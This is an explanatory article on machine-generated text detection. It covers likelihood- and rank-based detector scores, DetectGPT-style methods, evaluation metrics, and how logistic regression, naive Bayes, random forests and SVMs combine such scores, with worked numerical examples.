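# Detecting machine-generated text with classifiers trained on detector scores

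## What is a detector score, and why train a classifier on it?

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Schools, publishers, scientific conferences and social media platforms all want to do this, but readers do it badly without help. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) gave 35 students in a university language-processing course 90 seconds to pick out the human-written texts from a set of five. The students were right 54% of the time unaided, and 72% of the time with a coloured overlay showing how predictable each word was to a language model.

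A language model can assign a probability to each word in a text, and machine text tends to use more probable words than human text does. A detector score is a number, usually computed from those probabilities, that tends to be higher (or lower) for machine text. A zero-shot detector flags every text whose score falls on one side of a chosen threshold, and it needs no training on labelled examples. A score classifier is a standard supervised method, such as logistic regression or a random forest, that takes one or more detector scores as inputs and learns from labelled human and machine texts to classify new ones.

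The generator is the language model that wrote the machine text, and the scoring model is the one that computes the probabilities. They may be the same model, but often they are not, and this difference causes many of the problems with these detectors.

### From word probabilities to scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. To score an existing text, the program feeds it to the model and records, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next.

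Write the text as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and write $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ for the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. The simplest score is the average log-likelihood:

$$\text{LL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Machine text tends to have a higher log-likelihood (LL) than human text. Many papers use perplexity instead, which is $e^{-\text{LL}}$, so a low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

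Rank ignores the size of the probability and keeps only its place in the order. Sort the vocabulary from most to least probable at position $i$, and let $r_i$ be the place of the token that appears there. The average rank and the average log-rank are

$$\text{Rank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \qquad\qquad \text{LogRank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log r_i$$

Both tend to be lower for machine text. The GLTR features, named after Gehrmann and colleagues' tool, use the same ranks to measure the share of words in each of four bins, which are the top 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and beyond 1,000. They assume that generators mostly choose the words a model ranks as most likely, while people choose less likely words more often. Using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to rank words, Gehrmann and colleagues found that human texts used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated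 texts did.

Entropy measures how widely the model's prediction spreads over the vocabulary before the next token arrives:

$$\text{Entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{<i}) \log p(w \mid x_{<i})$$

The inner sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, so the text affects the score only through the contexts it creates. Whether a high or a low value indicates machine-generated text is less settled for this score than for the others.

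A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Take the sentence "The cat sat on linoleum", treat each word as one token, and suppose a scoring model gives these values (logarithms are natural):

| Word | Probability | Log probability | Rank | Log rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 | 1 | 0.00 |
| cat | 0.01 | −4.61 | 15 | 2.71 |
| sat | 0.10 | −2.30 | 2 | 0.69 |
| on | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1 | 0.00 |
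| linoleum | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 900 | 6.80 |

The log probabilities add up to −18.42, so the average log-likelihood is −18.42 / 5 = −3.68. The log ranks add up to 10.20, so the average log-rank is 2.04. Replacing "linoleum" with "it", which has probability 0.05 and rank 4, raises the average log-likelihood to −2.44 and lowers the average log-rank to 0.96, so both scores move towards the machine side. The plain average rank drops from 183.8 to 4.6, almost entirely because of one word, which is a good reason to take logarithms. The GLTR shares change from 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 to 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. The entropy can't be calculated from the table because it depends on the whole distribution at each position.

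*DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) combines two of these quantities into the log-likelihood log-rank ratio (LRR), which is −LL divided by LogRank. LRR tends to be larger for machine text. In the example, LRR rises from 1.81 to 2.55 when "it" replaces "linoleum".

In practice, human and machine texts overlap a good deal on any of these scores. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports GPT-2 perplexities for 200 texts from M4, a collection covering several generators. Human texts averaged 40.0 with a standard deviation of 19.3, and machine texts averaged 30.2 with a standard deviation of 12.2. The machine average is lower, as expected, but the gap between the averages is smaller than either standard deviation.

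### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector computes the average log-likelihood of each of ten texts. The five machine-generated texts score −2.0, −2.2, −2.4, −2.6 and −3.2. The five human-written texts score −2.5, −3.0, −3.4, −3.7 and −3.9.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text. The example has 25 pairs of one machine text and one human text, and the machine text scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that human texts tend to score higher than machine texts.

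Labeling a text as human or machine requires choosing a threshold, which computing AUROC does not. If the detector flags every text scoring above −3.3, it catches all five machine texts and wrongly flags two of the five human texts. Its true positive rate, the share of machine texts correctly flagged, is 1.0, and its false positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, is 0.4. A stricter threshold of −2.45 gives a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.

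F1 summarizes a threshold's performance in one number, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. It is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate $R$ (also called recall) and the precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that are machine text. The stricter threshold has a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. The looser one has a higher F1, 0.83, even though its precision is only 5/7 and it wrongly flags two in five human writers.

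For this reason, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, argue that AUROC and F1 alone are inadequate, and report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Such a strict standard makes sense when there are many texts to check. According to Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference had over 75,000 peer reviews. At that scale, a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct.

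### DetectGPT and its successors

The scores so far measure how predictable a text is, so formulaic human text can look machine-generated. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. It hypothesizes that text from a model sits near a local peak of that model's log probability. If so, small rewrites of machine text should lower its log probability, while small rewrites of human text may lower or raise it.

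1. Mask randomly chosen two-word spans of the text until the gaps cover 15% of its words.
2. Have T5, a language model that can fill gaps, write new words into them. Repeat both steps to get $k$ rewrites $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$, typically 100.
3. Compute the log probability of the original and of every rewrite with the scoring model.
4. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's value. The result is the perturbation discrepancy:

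$$d = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_j)$$

5. Divide $d$ by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities. This normalisation typically adds about 0.02 to the AUROC.

Again with invented numbers, a machine text might have a log probability of −300 and its three rewrites −306, −310 and −314. The rewrites average −310 with a standard deviation of 4, so $d$ is 10 and the normalised score is 2.5. A human text at −300 with rewrites at −295, −299 and −303 has a $d$ of −1 and the same standard deviation, so its score is −0.25.

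Mitchell and colleagues also show that $d$ approximates a measure of curvature, if log probability is treated as a surface over a space of meanings. The average drop after a small random step is proportional to the negative trace of the Hessian, which is minus the sum of the surface's second derivatives. At a peak those derivatives are negative, so $d$ is positive. This relies on treating T5's rewrites as small, symmetric steps between sensible texts, which is an idealisation, but the quality of the rewrites matters in practice. Detection was poor when Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random words, because random words make almost any text less probable, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

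When the model that generated the text also scored it, DetectGPT had the highest AUROC in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and generator. On news articles from the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier score. Su and colleagues developed a related score, the normalised perturbed log-rank (NPR), which divides the average log-rank of the rewrites by the log-rank of the original. Machine text tends to have a higher NPR because rewriting changes its ranks more.

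Both methods are slow because the scoring model has to process every rewrite. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the original text as context and sampling alternative tokens at each position from the model's own predictions. One pass of the scoring model is enough for 10,000 such samples. The score is $(\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu})/\tilde{\sigma}$, where $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the samples' log probabilities. It is about 3 for machine text and about 0 for human text. If one model does both the sampling and the scoring, the numerator is the text's log-likelihood plus its entropy, both summed over the tokens, so it is positive when the words are more probable than expected in that context. Fast-DetectGPT took four minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT about 22 hours. Its results also show why AUROC should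 be reported alongside other measures. On stories, the AUROC was only slightly higher for ChatGPT text (0.99) than for GPT-4 text (0.96), but Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of the ChatGPT stories at a false positive rate of 1% and needed a rate of nearly 10% to catch 89% of the GPT-4 stories.

Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, corrects for context by dividing a text's log-perplexity under one model by a cross-perplexity computed from two closely related models. The cross-perplexity is the average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions at each position, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other. A ratio below 0.901 indicates machine text. To show why the correction is needed, they use a prompt asking for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. GPT-4's answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because a detector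 doesn't have the prompt that made those words likely. Its ratio was 0.73, well below the threshold. However, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports an AUROC of only 0.217 for Binoculars on its 200 texts. An AUROC that far below 0.5 usually means that the ranking is reversed, not that the signal is absent. Since low Binoculars scores indicate machine text, a sign error could have caused this, in which case the corrected AUROC would be 0.783.

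### Why the scoring model should match the generator

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, explain the advantage of a matched scoring model. On long texts, the log-perplexity settles at the scoring model's own entropy if that model wrote the text, and at the cross-entropy between the true source and the scoring model if someone or something else did.

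Suppose a scoring model has a vocabulary of two words and always gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. On long samples of its own output, the log-perplexity is about 0.50. On text by a person who uses the two words equally often, it is about 0.92, and a detector can use this gap of 0.42 to distinguish the two sources. If a different generator writes the machine text, using the words 60% and 40% of the time, the log-perplexity of that text is about 0.78, which reduces the gap by two thirds.

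A mismatch can also help if the other generator favours the same words more strongly than the scoring model does. Text from a generator that uses the favourite word 95% of the time settles at 0.29, further from the human writer than the scoring model's own text. Lowering a generator's temperature setting has a similar effect, because it concentrates the generator's choices on the most probable tokens. In tests by Su and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the AUROC of the log-likelihood score from 0.81 to 0.99.

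Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, state the general relation for any score that rises or falls steadily with the likelihood of the text. Its AUROC increases with

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q') - D_{KL}(Q \parallel Q')$$

where $P$ is the distribution of human text, $Q$ that of the scoring model and $Q'$ that of the generator, and $D_{KL}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a given generator, the choice of scoring model affects only the term after the minus sign, and that term is zero when the two models are identical.

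Experiments mostly agree, including for DetectGPT, which this result does not cover. Ong and Quek (2024), in *Applying Ensemble Methods to Model-Agnostic Machine-Generated Text Detection*, ran DetectGPT with every pairing of three small models. These are the AUROCs on English news:

| Generator | Scored by GPT-Neo | Scored by GPT-2 | Scored by GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
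| GPT-2 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

In every row, detection works best when the scoring model matches the generator. Some mismatches make little difference, while others do worse than chance. When GPT-2-medium scored GPT-Neo's articles, the human articles usually looked more machine-like than GPT-Neo's. Bao and colleagues used larger models and found a smaller average loss. DetectGPT's average AUROC over five generators fell from 0.955 when each generator scored its own text to 0.874 when a single stand-in model scored all of it.

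A stand-in is often unavoidable because the model that wrote a text may be unknown or closed. Radvand and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude interface, for example, does not return token probabilities. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) found that smaller models tend to make better stand-ins than larger ones. The study used 23 models to score text from 15 generators with a DetectGPT-style measure. The fully trained model that did best overall was OPT-125M, a very small model, which came within 0.07 AUROC of matched scoring on average. On ChatGPT text it reached 0.81, while the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model reached 0.58. The paper attributes this to large models fitting human writing well and giving lower likelihood to text from models smaller than themselves, so the contrast shrinks or reverses.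 This is consistent with the 0.25 in the table, where the scoring model was nearly three times the generator's size.

Simpler scores may better tolerate a mismatch between the scoring model and the model that generated the text. In *MGTBench*, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2-medium to score ChatGPT essays and got an F1 of 0.968 from log-likelihood but only 0.227 from DetectGPT. They suspect that the length of the essays weakened the effect of DetectGPT's rewrites. The mismatch is another possible explanation, although log-likelihood did well with the same scoring model.

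### What a classifier adds

Classifying a text by its detector score requires a threshold, which can be set using human texts alone. Saha and colleagues set thresholds for log-likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars so that none of the human-written reviews in a calibration set crossed them. On other reviews, Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the three, flagged 0.2% of the human ones and about 70% of the fully AI-generated ones. This method controls the false positive rate directly, but not the true positive rate. If labelled machine texts are also available, a classifier can learn the threshold that best separates the two groups, as He and colleagues did by fitting a logistic regression to each score.

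A threshold is not enough when there are several scores. The four GLTR shares have no obvious combined cut-off, and log-likelihood and log-rank have different scales, with one tending to rise as the other falls. A classifier can combine the scores by learning a weight for each. Gehrmann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the GLTR shares in 2019, and it separated the texts better than average word probability did. Ong and Quek gave their classifiers DetectGPT scores from several scoring models, hoping that some of those models would resemble an unknown generator.

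Training a classifier also settles the sign of each score, which is especially important for entropy. Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to have low entropy. Mitchell and colleagues more often found the opposite, so they treated high entropy as a sign of machine text, but even in their data this worked only for some kinds of text, with an average AUROC of 0.57 on news and 0.38 on stories. Su and colleagues used the same convention and got 0.52 at temperature 1 and 0.26 at temperature 0.5. Reversing the sign would turn that 0.26 into a fairly useful 0.74. A classifier trained on such texts would do this by giving entropy a negative weight, though that weight may not suit text from another generator.

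A detector that trains a classifier on scores is no longer zero-shot. Training requires labelled machine text from particular generators, and the classifier's accuracy on text from other generators can be much lower.

Score classifiers and fine-tuned detectors both learn from labelled examples, but a score classifier receives only a few averages computed from the text. A fine-tuned detector is a neural language model, often RoBERTa, that receives the text itself and is trained further to label it human or machine. The base version of RoBERTa has about 125 million adjustable parameters, while a logistic regression on the GLTR shares has five, one weight per share plus a constant. A score classifier can therefore learn from fewer examples. On essays by the model ChatGLM, He and colleagues got an F1 of 0.967 from log-likelihood with ten training examples and 0.970 with the full training set.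 Their fine-tuned BERT model, a relative of RoBERTa, scored 0.121 with ten examples but overtook log-likelihood with the full set. He and colleagues attribute its lead to context and coherence, which a model can pick up from the words themselves.

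## How do the four classifiers turn scores into a verdict?

Logistic regression, Gaussian naive Bayes, random forests and support vector machines all learn from a table with a row for each training text, a column for each detector score and a last column for the label, human or machine. They differ in the rule they learn. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the scores. Naive Bayes fits two bell curves to each score, one for each label. A random forest builds a hundred or more small flowcharts, and a support vector machine finds a boundary with as wide a gap around it as the data allow.

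### The common recipe

1. Collect texts by people and by one or more generators, and label them 0 for human and 1 for machine.
2. Compute the same $d$ scores for every text.
3. Standardise each score by subtracting its mean over the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Fit the classifier to the standardised scores $s_1, \dots, s_d$ and the labels.
5. For a new text, compute the scores, standardise them with the means and standard deviations from training, and use the fitted classifier to get a probability that a machine wrote it.
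6. Call the text machine-generated if the probability exceeds a threshold.

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, followed these steps on HC3, a collection of questions with answers from both people and ChatGPT. Machine answers tend to be longer, so a classifier could do well just by measuring length. To prevent this, they matched each human answer with a ChatGPT answer within 20% of its word count, which left 36,968 texts for training and 9,242 for testing. Most of their inputs describe style, such as comma density, and are not detector scores in the sense used here. Their larger set of more than 60 inputs includes some detector scores, such as the average GPT-2 perplexity of a text's sentences and how much it varies between sentences.

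The scores in step 2 can come from one scoring model or several. Ong and Quek computed a DetectGPT score with each of five models (the three GPT models in the earlier table, BERT and RoBERTa), so each text became a list of five numbers, or four when they left out the model that had generated the text. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, took 14 numbers from a single model. Four are the counts of words in the GLTR rank bins. For the other ten, they divided each word's probability by that of the most probable word at the same position and recorded how the ratios fell into ten bins between 0 and 1. For example, if a word has probability 0.1 and the most probable word has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, which falls into the third bin.

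Standardising matters because the scores have very different scales. When "it" replaced "linoleum" in the earlier example, the average log-likelihood changed by 1.24 and the average rank by 179. A support vector machine usually works with squared distances between texts. Without standardising, the change in rank would add about 32,000 to the squared distance, and the change in log-likelihood about 1.5. Scale affects logistic regression less, through its penalty on large weights. Random forests and naive Bayes hardly need standardising, since their thresholds and bell curves adjust to the scale of each score.

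The means and standard deviations should come from the training texts alone, as they did for Baidya and colleagues' larger set of inputs. If the test texts were included, the test would no longer simulate using the detector on new text. Some scores may be missing, for instance because a text is too short. Baidya and colleagues replaced missing scores with the median from the training texts.

Each classifier also has a few settings to choose before fitting. Ong and Quek used grid search, which tries every combination from a list of candidate values and keeps the best. The default settings of scikit-learn, the free Python library they used, worked almost as well.

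### Logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each score by a weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$z = b + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_d s_d \qquad\qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The total $z$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$. A $z$ of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a $z$ of 2 means 0.88, and a $z$ of −2 means 0.12.

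Fitting means finding the weights and the constant that minimise a cost. Let $y_i$ be the label of training text $i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ the probability the current weights give it. If all $n$ texts count equally, the cost in scikit-learn's *Linear Models* with an L2 penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-y_i \log \hat{p}_i - (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\Big] + \frac{1}{2nC}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2$$

The part in square brackets is the log loss. For a machine text it is 0.11 if the predicted probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.61 if it is 0.01, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. No formula gives the best weights, so the program approaches them step by step. Each text shifts the weights in proportion to its error, $y_i - \hat{p}_i$, multiplied by its scores. A machine text with a predicted probability of 0.3 has an error of 0.7 and shifts the weights in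 the direction that would raise its own probability. At the optimum the errors add up to zero, so the average predicted probability over the training texts equals the share of machine texts among them.

The last term is the L2 penalty, and a smaller $C$ makes it stronger. It keeps the weights finite when a score separates the training texts perfectly. Without it, doubling all the weights and the constant would always reduce the log loss, so the fit would never converge. The penalty also selects the solution with the smallest weights when redundant scores allow infinitely many equivalent ones. For example, the four GLTR shares always add up to 1, so adding 5 to each of their weights and subtracting 5 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Standardising changes these numbers but doesn't remove the redundancy.

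With only one score, logistic regression amounts to a threshold. The probability rises steadily with the score if the weight $w$ is positive and falls steadily if it is negative, so $\hat{p} > 0.5$ exactly when the score is on one particular side of $-b/w$. The AUROC is the same as for the raw score unless training gives the score a negative weight, which reverses the order of the texts.

### Gaussian naive Bayes

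Naive Bayes works the other way round. It describes how the scores behave in human text and in machine text, then uses Bayes' theorem to ask which description fits the new text better. The Gaussian version assumes that each score follows a bell curve within each class:

$$P(y \mid s) \;\propto\; P(y)\prod_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_{jy}^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s_j - \mu_{jy})^2}{2\sigma_{jy}^2}\right)$$

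Here $\mu_{jy}$ and $\sigma_{jy}^2$ are the mean and variance of score $j$ among the training texts of class $y$, and $P(y)$ is the share of training texts in that class. The probability that a text is machine-generated is the right-hand side's value for machine divided by the sum of its values for human and machine. Fitting requires only averages, with no search. Five scores require ten means and ten variances, and scikit-learn's *Naive Bayes* notes that the method needs little training data.

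In Gaussian naive Bayes, a score with the same variance in both classes contributes a straight line to the log-odds, as in logistic regression. If the variances differ, the contribution is a curve. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports GPT-2 perplexities with a mean of 40.0 and a standard deviation of 19.3 for human texts, and 30.2 and 12.2 for machine texts. With these values and equal class sizes, the classifier would label a text as machine-generated if its perplexity lay between about 5.4 and 42. A text with a perplexity of 3 would count as human, even though it is more predictable than almost anything a person writes, because the human bell curve is wider and therefore higher at both extremes. Perplexity can't go below 1 and tends to have a long upper tail, so a bell curve describes it poorly. Its logarithm is usually a better input.

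The formula is called "naive" because it multiplies the curves, which is correct only if the scores are independent within each class. For human texts, for example, knowing one score must not help predict the others. Detector scores computed from the same word probabilities can't meet this condition. Log-likelihood and log-rank are correlated, and the GLTR shares depend on each other arithmetically.

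If someone accidentally enters the same score twice, naive Bayes counts its evidence twice. Suppose the score has a mean of 0 in human text and 2 in machine text, with a variance of 1 in both. On its own it gives log-odds of $2s - 2$, so a text scoring 1.5 has log-odds of 1 and a probability of 0.73. The duplicate raises the probability to 0.88, and ten copies raise it to 0.99995. The verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but the probability is far too high. scikit-learn's documentation warns in general against taking the method's probabilities too seriously, even though it often classifies well. If the scores are related but not identical, the verdict can also be wrong, as the two-score example below shows.

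### Random forest

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree is a flowchart of questions such as "is the log-likelihood above −2.45?", and each question splits the texts into two groups. To choose a question, the program tries the available scores and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the purest groups. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index. For two classes it is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of machine texts in the group, so it is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix.

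The ten log-likelihoods used earlier to explain AUROC can serve as an example here too. The machine texts scored −2.0, −2.2, −2.4, −2.6 and −3.2, and the human texts scored −2.5, −3.0, −3.4, −3.7 and −3.9. The impurity starts at 0.5.

- A split at −2.8, in the middle, leaves four machine texts and one human text above, and one machine text and four human texts below. Both groups have an impurity of 0.32, and so does the average.
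- A split at −2.45 leaves three machine texts above, with an impurity of 0, and two machine and five human texts below, with an impurity of 0.41. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.29.

The splits at −2.45 and −3.3 are equally good, and better than any other. If the program chooses −2.45 first, the best second split is at −3.3. The tree then gives a text a machine probability of 1 if its score is above −2.45, 0.5 if it is between the two thresholds, and 0 if it is below −3.3, because these are the shares of machine texts in the three groups.

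A single tree like this depends heavily on the particular training texts. If the machine text at −2.4 had scored −2.55, the top threshold would have moved. Scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes how forests reduce this problem with two kinds of randomness. Each tree learns from a bootstrap sample of $n$ texts drawn with replacement from the $n$ training texts, so some texts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. At each split, the program can also search only a random subset of the scores, typically about the square root of their number. With five scores, that means two. The trees then make partly different errors, and averaging cancels some of them.

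In Leo Breiman's original 2001 method, each tree votes for a class. scikit-learn instead averages the trees' probabilities, which can give a different verdict. If three trees give a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 of being machine-generated, the average is 0.57 and the text counts as machine-generated, although two of the three trees would vote for human. Baidya and colleagues used 100 trees for their smaller set of inputs and allowed at most ten questions in a row, so each tree could sort texts into up to 1,024 groups.

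A forest can follow patterns that a weighted sum can't, such as a score that indicates machine text at both very high and very low values, but it is harder to inspect. Forests provide a measure of each input's importance, based on how much splitting on it reduces impurity. However, this measure is calculated from the training texts and may not show which scores matter on new ones.

Trees also behave differently from logistic regression outside the range of the training data. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* notes that their predictions are piecewise constant, which makes them bad at extrapolation. In the example, a text with a log-likelihood of −0.5 gets the same probability as one at −2.0, the highest value in training. Logistic regression would give more extreme probabilities as the log-likelihood rose. The flat output is safer if the trend stops at the edge of the training data and worse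 if it continues, but the training data can't show which is true.

### Support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Its simplest form computes the same kind of weighted sum as logistic regression, $f(s) = w \cdot s + b$. The sign of $f$ gives the verdict, with human text labeled −1 and machine text +1. The gap, or margin, is the strip where $f$ lies between −1 and 1. Its width is $2/\lVert w \rVert$, so small weights mean a wide margin.

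Human and machine texts overlap on most scores, so the method has to allow some texts inside the margin or on the wrong side. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* gives the problem as

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\zeta}\;\; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\zeta_i \qquad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(s_i) \geq 1 - \zeta_i, \quad \zeta_i \geq 0$$

The slack $\zeta_i$ measures how far text $i$ falls short of its side of the margin. A machine text with $f = 1.4$ has a slack of 0, one with $f = 0.3$ has 0.7, and one with $f = -0.5$, which the boundary misclassifies, has 1.5. A large $C$ penalizes slack heavily, so the boundary bends to classify more training texts correctly, while a small $C$ allows more errors in exchange for a wider margin.

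Texts well outside the margin on the correct side have no slack and don't affect the boundary. Only the remaining texts, the support vectors, determine it. In logistic regression every text has some influence, however small, because the log loss never reaches zero. For example, it is still 0.22 at $z = 1.4$.

For curved boundaries, an SVM replaces the weighted sum of scores with a weighted sum of similarities to the support vectors:

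$$f(s) = \sum_{i \in SV} \alpha_i y_i K(s_i, s) + b \qquad\qquad K(s_i, s) = \exp\!\left(-\gamma \lVert s_i - s \rVert^2\right)$$

Fitting sets the coefficients $\alpha_i$, which lie between 0 and $C$. $K$ is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which equals 1 for two texts with identical scores and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. With $\gamma = 0.5$, two texts at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and at a distance of 3 their similarity is 0.01. Support vectors close to the new text therefore push $f$ towards their own label. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the neighbourhood where this happens, and if $\gamma$ is too large, the boundary wraps around individual training texts. scikit-learn's documentation recommends searching over exponentially spaced values of $C$ and $\gamma$, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

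Far from every support vector, the similarities approach zero and $f$ approaches the constant $b$. The sign of $b$ then determines the label of an extreme text, regardless of the direction in which it is extreme. Doubling the number of texts also multiplies the training time by roughly four to eight, which is noticeable with tens of thousands of texts.

The value of $f$ isn't a probability. Platt scaling converts it into one by fitting a small logistic regression with $f$ as its only input:

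$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Af + B}}$$

The values of $f$ for this second fit should come from texts the SVM was not trained on, so the program divides the training texts into five parts and scores each part with an SVM trained on the other four. According to scikit-learn's documentation, this procedure takes a lot of computation, and the SVM can label a text as machine-generated while Platt scaling gives it a probability below 0.5, because $B$ moves the midpoint away from $f = 0$. Version 1.9 of scikit-learn deprecated the SVM's built-in probability option in favor of the library's general calibration tool.

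Ong and Quek used probabilities because AUROC requires a continuous output and the classifiers produced only labels by default. For an SVM, $f$ itself would have been enough, because Platt scaling keeps the texts in the same order when $A$ is negative, as it normally is, and so leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### An example with two correlated scores

Suppose a detector uses two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Both average 0 in human text, while in machine text $s_1$ averages 2 and $s_2$ averages 1. Each score follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 in both classes, and half the texts come from a machine. The two scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, so a human text with $s_1$ well above the human average usually has an above-average $s_2$ too.

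With equal variances and correlations in both classes, the best possible rule is a weighted sum. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances and $\delta = (2, 1)$ is the difference between the class means, the weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.33 \\ -1.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

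and the constant is $-\frac{1}{2}\delta \cdot w = -2.5$. Logistic regression approaches this rule as the number of training texts grows. Naive Bayes ignores the correlation, which is the same as replacing 0.8 with 0, and ends up with different weights however much data it has:

| Rule | Log-odds | Probability for a text at (1, 1) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal linear rule | $3.33s_1 - 1.67s_2 - 2.5$ | 0.30 | 0.94 |
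| Naive Bayes | $2s_1 + s_2 - 2.5$ | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| $s_1$ alone | $2s_1 - 2$ | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The two classifiers give different verdicts for the text at (1, 1). Naive Bayes with both scores ranks texts worse than $s_1$ does alone, even though the added score is useful.

The weight on $s_2$ is negative because, among texts with the same $s_1$, a lower $s_2$ points to a machine. This holds even though $s_2$ is higher on average in machine text and has an AUROC of 0.76 when used alone. Among human texts with $s_1 = 1$, the correlation implies an average $s_2$ of 0.8. Machine texts with $s_1 = 1$ are one unit below their own $s_1$ average of 2, so their $s_2$ should average 0.2, which is 0.8 below the average of 1 for all machine texts. The text at (1, 1) is exactly halfway between the class averages on $s_1$, and its $s_2$ is much closer to 0.8 than to 0.2, so it is probably human.

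Both scores may rise with a shared factor, such as how formulaic the writing is, while $s_1$ also responds to whether a machine wrote it. Subtracting some of $s_2$ from $s_1$ then removes part of the shared component. Several detectors have such a correction built in. The single-model version of Fast-DetectGPT, for example, adds the entropy to the log-likelihood for this purpose. A logistic regression with average log-likelihood and entropy as inputs could learn the same combination, averaged per token, by giving them equal positive weights before standardisation. It could also learn a combination that works better on its training texts.

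Naive Bayes can't make this correction. It looks at each score separately, finds that $s_2$ is higher in machine text, and gives it a positive weight. A formulaic human text has high values on both scores for a single reason, and naive Bayes treats them as two separate pieces of evidence. The size of the damage depends on the correlation:

| Correlation within each class | Ideal weight on $s_1$ | Ideal weight on $s_2$ | AUROC, ideal rule | AUROC, naive Bayes |
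|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 3.33 | −1.67 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 10.77 | −9.23 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Naive Bayes matches the ideal rule when the correlation is 0. At 0.5, $s_2$ adds nothing to $s_1$, and the ideal rule ignores it. Above 0.5, $s_2$ becomes useful again as a correction to $s_1$, so the ideal rule improves while naive Bayes keeps getting worse. The ideal rule's weights at 0.95 are of some concern, however, because they are large and nearly cancel. The verdict then depends on a small difference between two almost identical scores, which a different generator could easily change.

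The probabilities from naive Bayes are also wrong. At a correlation of 0.8, its log-odds are about 1.6 times as large as they should be, so only 79% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.90 are machine-generated. Even so, its average AUROC on real scores in Ong and Quek's experiments was only 0.02 below that of logistic regression.

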